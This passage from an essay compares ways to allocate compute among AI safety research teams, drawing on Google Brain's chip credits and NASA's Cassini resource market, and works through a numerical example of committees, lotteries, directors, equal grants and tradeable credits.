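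Google Brain, one of Google's former AI labs, came fairly close to this system. According to Advisor Perspectives, Brain's researchers each received credits to buy chips internally and pursued their own projects with little supervision. In 2017, Brain researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although it is unclear how much the credits contributed. In 2023, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure, to catch up with its AI competitors.

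The credits supported many separate ideas, while Google now wanted a few very large models, so the merger doesn't prove that the credits were a mistake. A large training run needs thousands of chips in the same place at the same time. Alignment research has the same problem on a smaller scale. A team with a 25,000-chip-hour allowance could never train a frontier model to test a safeguard, however long it waited, unless other teams gave up their shares.

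### Credits that teams can trade

Teams could assemble enough compute for a big experiment by trading their allowances. Ivan Sutherland described an early version of this in *A futures market in computer time* (1968). Users bid for time on a shared computer, and the price rose and fell with demand. The operators could give more important projects higher priority. The auction also avoided the swings in use that were common under monthly schemes.

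A host can auction chip time for credits that have no value outside the facility, so a rich company can't win simply by spending more money. If chips are scarce in the month before a major conference, they will cost more credits then. A team with no deadline can save credits by waiting, so no committee has to decide whose deadline matters.

NASA tried trading on a larger scale when it built Cassini, which left for Saturn in 1997. Each instrument team had a yearly budget and limits on its instrument's mass, power and data rate. On most missions, managers hold back a reserve for teams that run into trouble. The economist Robin Hanson (1999), who managed Cassini's market as a doctoral student, explained in an email that this rewards whoever looks most desperate at the last minute. Matson (2011), who was Cassini's project scientist, writes in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* that teams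 also hide unused resources so that nobody can take them, and that those who declare themselves bankrupt early do better than those who struggle on with what they have.

Cassini's managers instead gave the teams the whole reserve, about 15%, at the start. A team that needed more had to trade for it. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) gives an example of a three-way deal in which one team gives mass to a second, which gives money to a third, which gives power to the first. Software and a broker helped teams find such deals. Teams could also lend money they didn't need that year at interest. Three senior managers could veto trades. NASA guaranteed a place on the spacecraft to any instrument that arrived on time and within its limits.

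Cassini's instrument teams traded resources, and over four years the total cost of the 12 instruments on the main spacecraft grew by 0.9% while their total mass fell by 7%. Kosmann (2017), in *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance*, found that the instruments for 26 NASA science missions cost on average 74% more than their initial allocations. Terra, an Earth-observing satellite whose instrument teams also traded resources, had results similar to Cassini's.

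Trading probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Before the market opened, Cassini's managers negotiated a contract with every team and had experts check that each team could deliver. The guaranteed place gave teams another strong reason to stay within their limits. If the initial allocations included the 15% reserve, the teams also started with more room than the small cost growth suggests. Two missions are too few to separate these effects.

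NASA also tested a market for small experiments on the Space Shuttle, which competed for lockers, power and crew time. *A Market-Based Mechanism for Allocating Space Shuttle Secondary Payload Priority* (Ledyard, Porter and Wessen, 2025), a Shuttle-era study, compared a token market with the agency's committee process in laboratory experiments, and most participants did better under the market. But good laboratory results haven't always persuaded managers. According to Wessen's thesis, *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems*, a market for time on the antennas used to contact distant spacecraft never got permission to go beyond the experimental phase. Wessen and Porter say that people could see how it might work but thought the consequences of failure would be too great. They also expect resistance from people skilled at getting what they want from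 the existing system.

The loans may be the most useful part of Cassini's system for an AI host. Chip-hours are useless once they expire, as spare mass was once Cassini had launched. An alignment team waiting for security clearance in March could lend 100,000 chip-hours to a team that was ready to run, and get them back in September. Without loans, the first team would have a reason to hold on to its hours until the host took them away.

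Other kinds of trades would be harder to find. One Cassini team might have spare power while another had spare mass, but most alignment teams are short of compute. They might trade chip-hours for an engineer's time or a cleaned dataset, though probably not often enough to sustain a market.

The host would have to bar capability teams from buying safety credits, because they would pay well for them and the floor would gradually go to capability research. It should probably also ban cash sales between safety teams. Otherwise, a small non-profit short of money for salaries might sell its compute to the best-funded group in the field.

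Someone also has to decide how many credits each team starts with. Wessen and Porter suggest dividing them equally, by past budgets or by past use of the resource, and admit that no answer is perfect. Past budgets and past use both favour established groups. If the host gave more credits to teams with better plans, it would need a panel to judge the plans. *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management* (Ledyard, Porter and Rangel, 1994), the research behind Cassini's exchange, showed in experiments that different trading rules produce different results. A host should therefore test its rules with a small amount of compute first.

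### Dividing 100 units

Suppose a host has 100 units of safety compute a year, each enough for one of Geodesic's 20,000-chip-hour runs. Ten teams request 20 units each for a large experiment, and 100 teams request 1 unit each for a small one, for a total of 300 units.

A committee could give all the compute to large experiments or all of it to small ones, depending on its ranking. To prevent this, the host might set aside 60 units for large requests and 40 for small ones, roughly in proportion to demand. The committee would then choose 3 large experiments and 40 small ones.

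A partial lottery with the same split would serve the same number of teams. Reviewers might accept the best large proposal and the best 10 small ones, and reject the worst 2 large ones and the worst 20 small ones. The host would then draw 2 of the remaining 7 large proposals and 30 of the remaining 70 small ones.

A director could fund any combination of large studies and small experiments. One who cared most about deception might fund 4 large studies of it and 20 small experiments to check their results. Another might fund only small experiments.

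Equal grants would give each of the 110 teams 0.91 units. Small teams would have to stop their runs about 9% early, which some could tolerate. The ten large teams would have 9.1 units between them, less than half what one large experiment needs.

If teams could trade those grants, the ten large teams could pool theirs and borrow the grants of 12 small teams to get the 20 units needed for one large experiment. The other 88 small teams would hold 80 units. If 8 of them lent their grants to the rest, 80 small experiments could run in full.

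| Method | Large experiments completed, of 10 | Small experiments completed, of 100 | What determines who gets compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 3 | 40 | The reviewers' ranking |
| One director (example) | 4 | 20 | The director's judgement |
| Partial lottery | 3 | 40 | Reviewers at the top and bottom, chance in the middle |
| Equal grants | 0 | 0, though all 100 get 91% of their request | The list of eligible teams |
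| Equal grants with trading | 1 | 80 | What teams can offer one another |
| Mixture | 3 | 35 | A panel, a draw and a director |

Trading completes the most experiments, but it disadvantages the large teams. They receive only 9.1 units a year between them, so after repaying their loans, together they could run one large experiment about every two years. The last of the ten teams would wait more than 20 years. The number of completed experiments is also a poor measure of success, because researchers might learn more from one large experiment on a frontier model than from 20 small ones, or much less.

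Under the mixed system, a panel would meet to award 60 units to 3 large experiments, because each bad choice would waste a fifth of the year's compute. Small proposals without serious flaws would enter a draw for 25 units. A director could give 10 units to urgent small experiments without waiting for the draw. All 110 teams would share the last 5 units without writing proposals, so each would get about 900 chip-hours to get its code working. Teams could also lend one another hours when their plans slipped.

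With the mixture, teams would complete five fewer small experiments than with the committee alone, but ten urgent ones could start almost immediately and every team would get some compute.

The host would have to guess at this split in the first year, but the draw would help it make a better guess later. Apart from luck, the 25 small teams that won would be much like the teams that entered and lost. A few years later, the host could compare what the two groups had achieved and estimate how much difference the compute had made. This would be much harder to learn from the panel's or the director's choices, because the teams they picked might have done better even without the compute.
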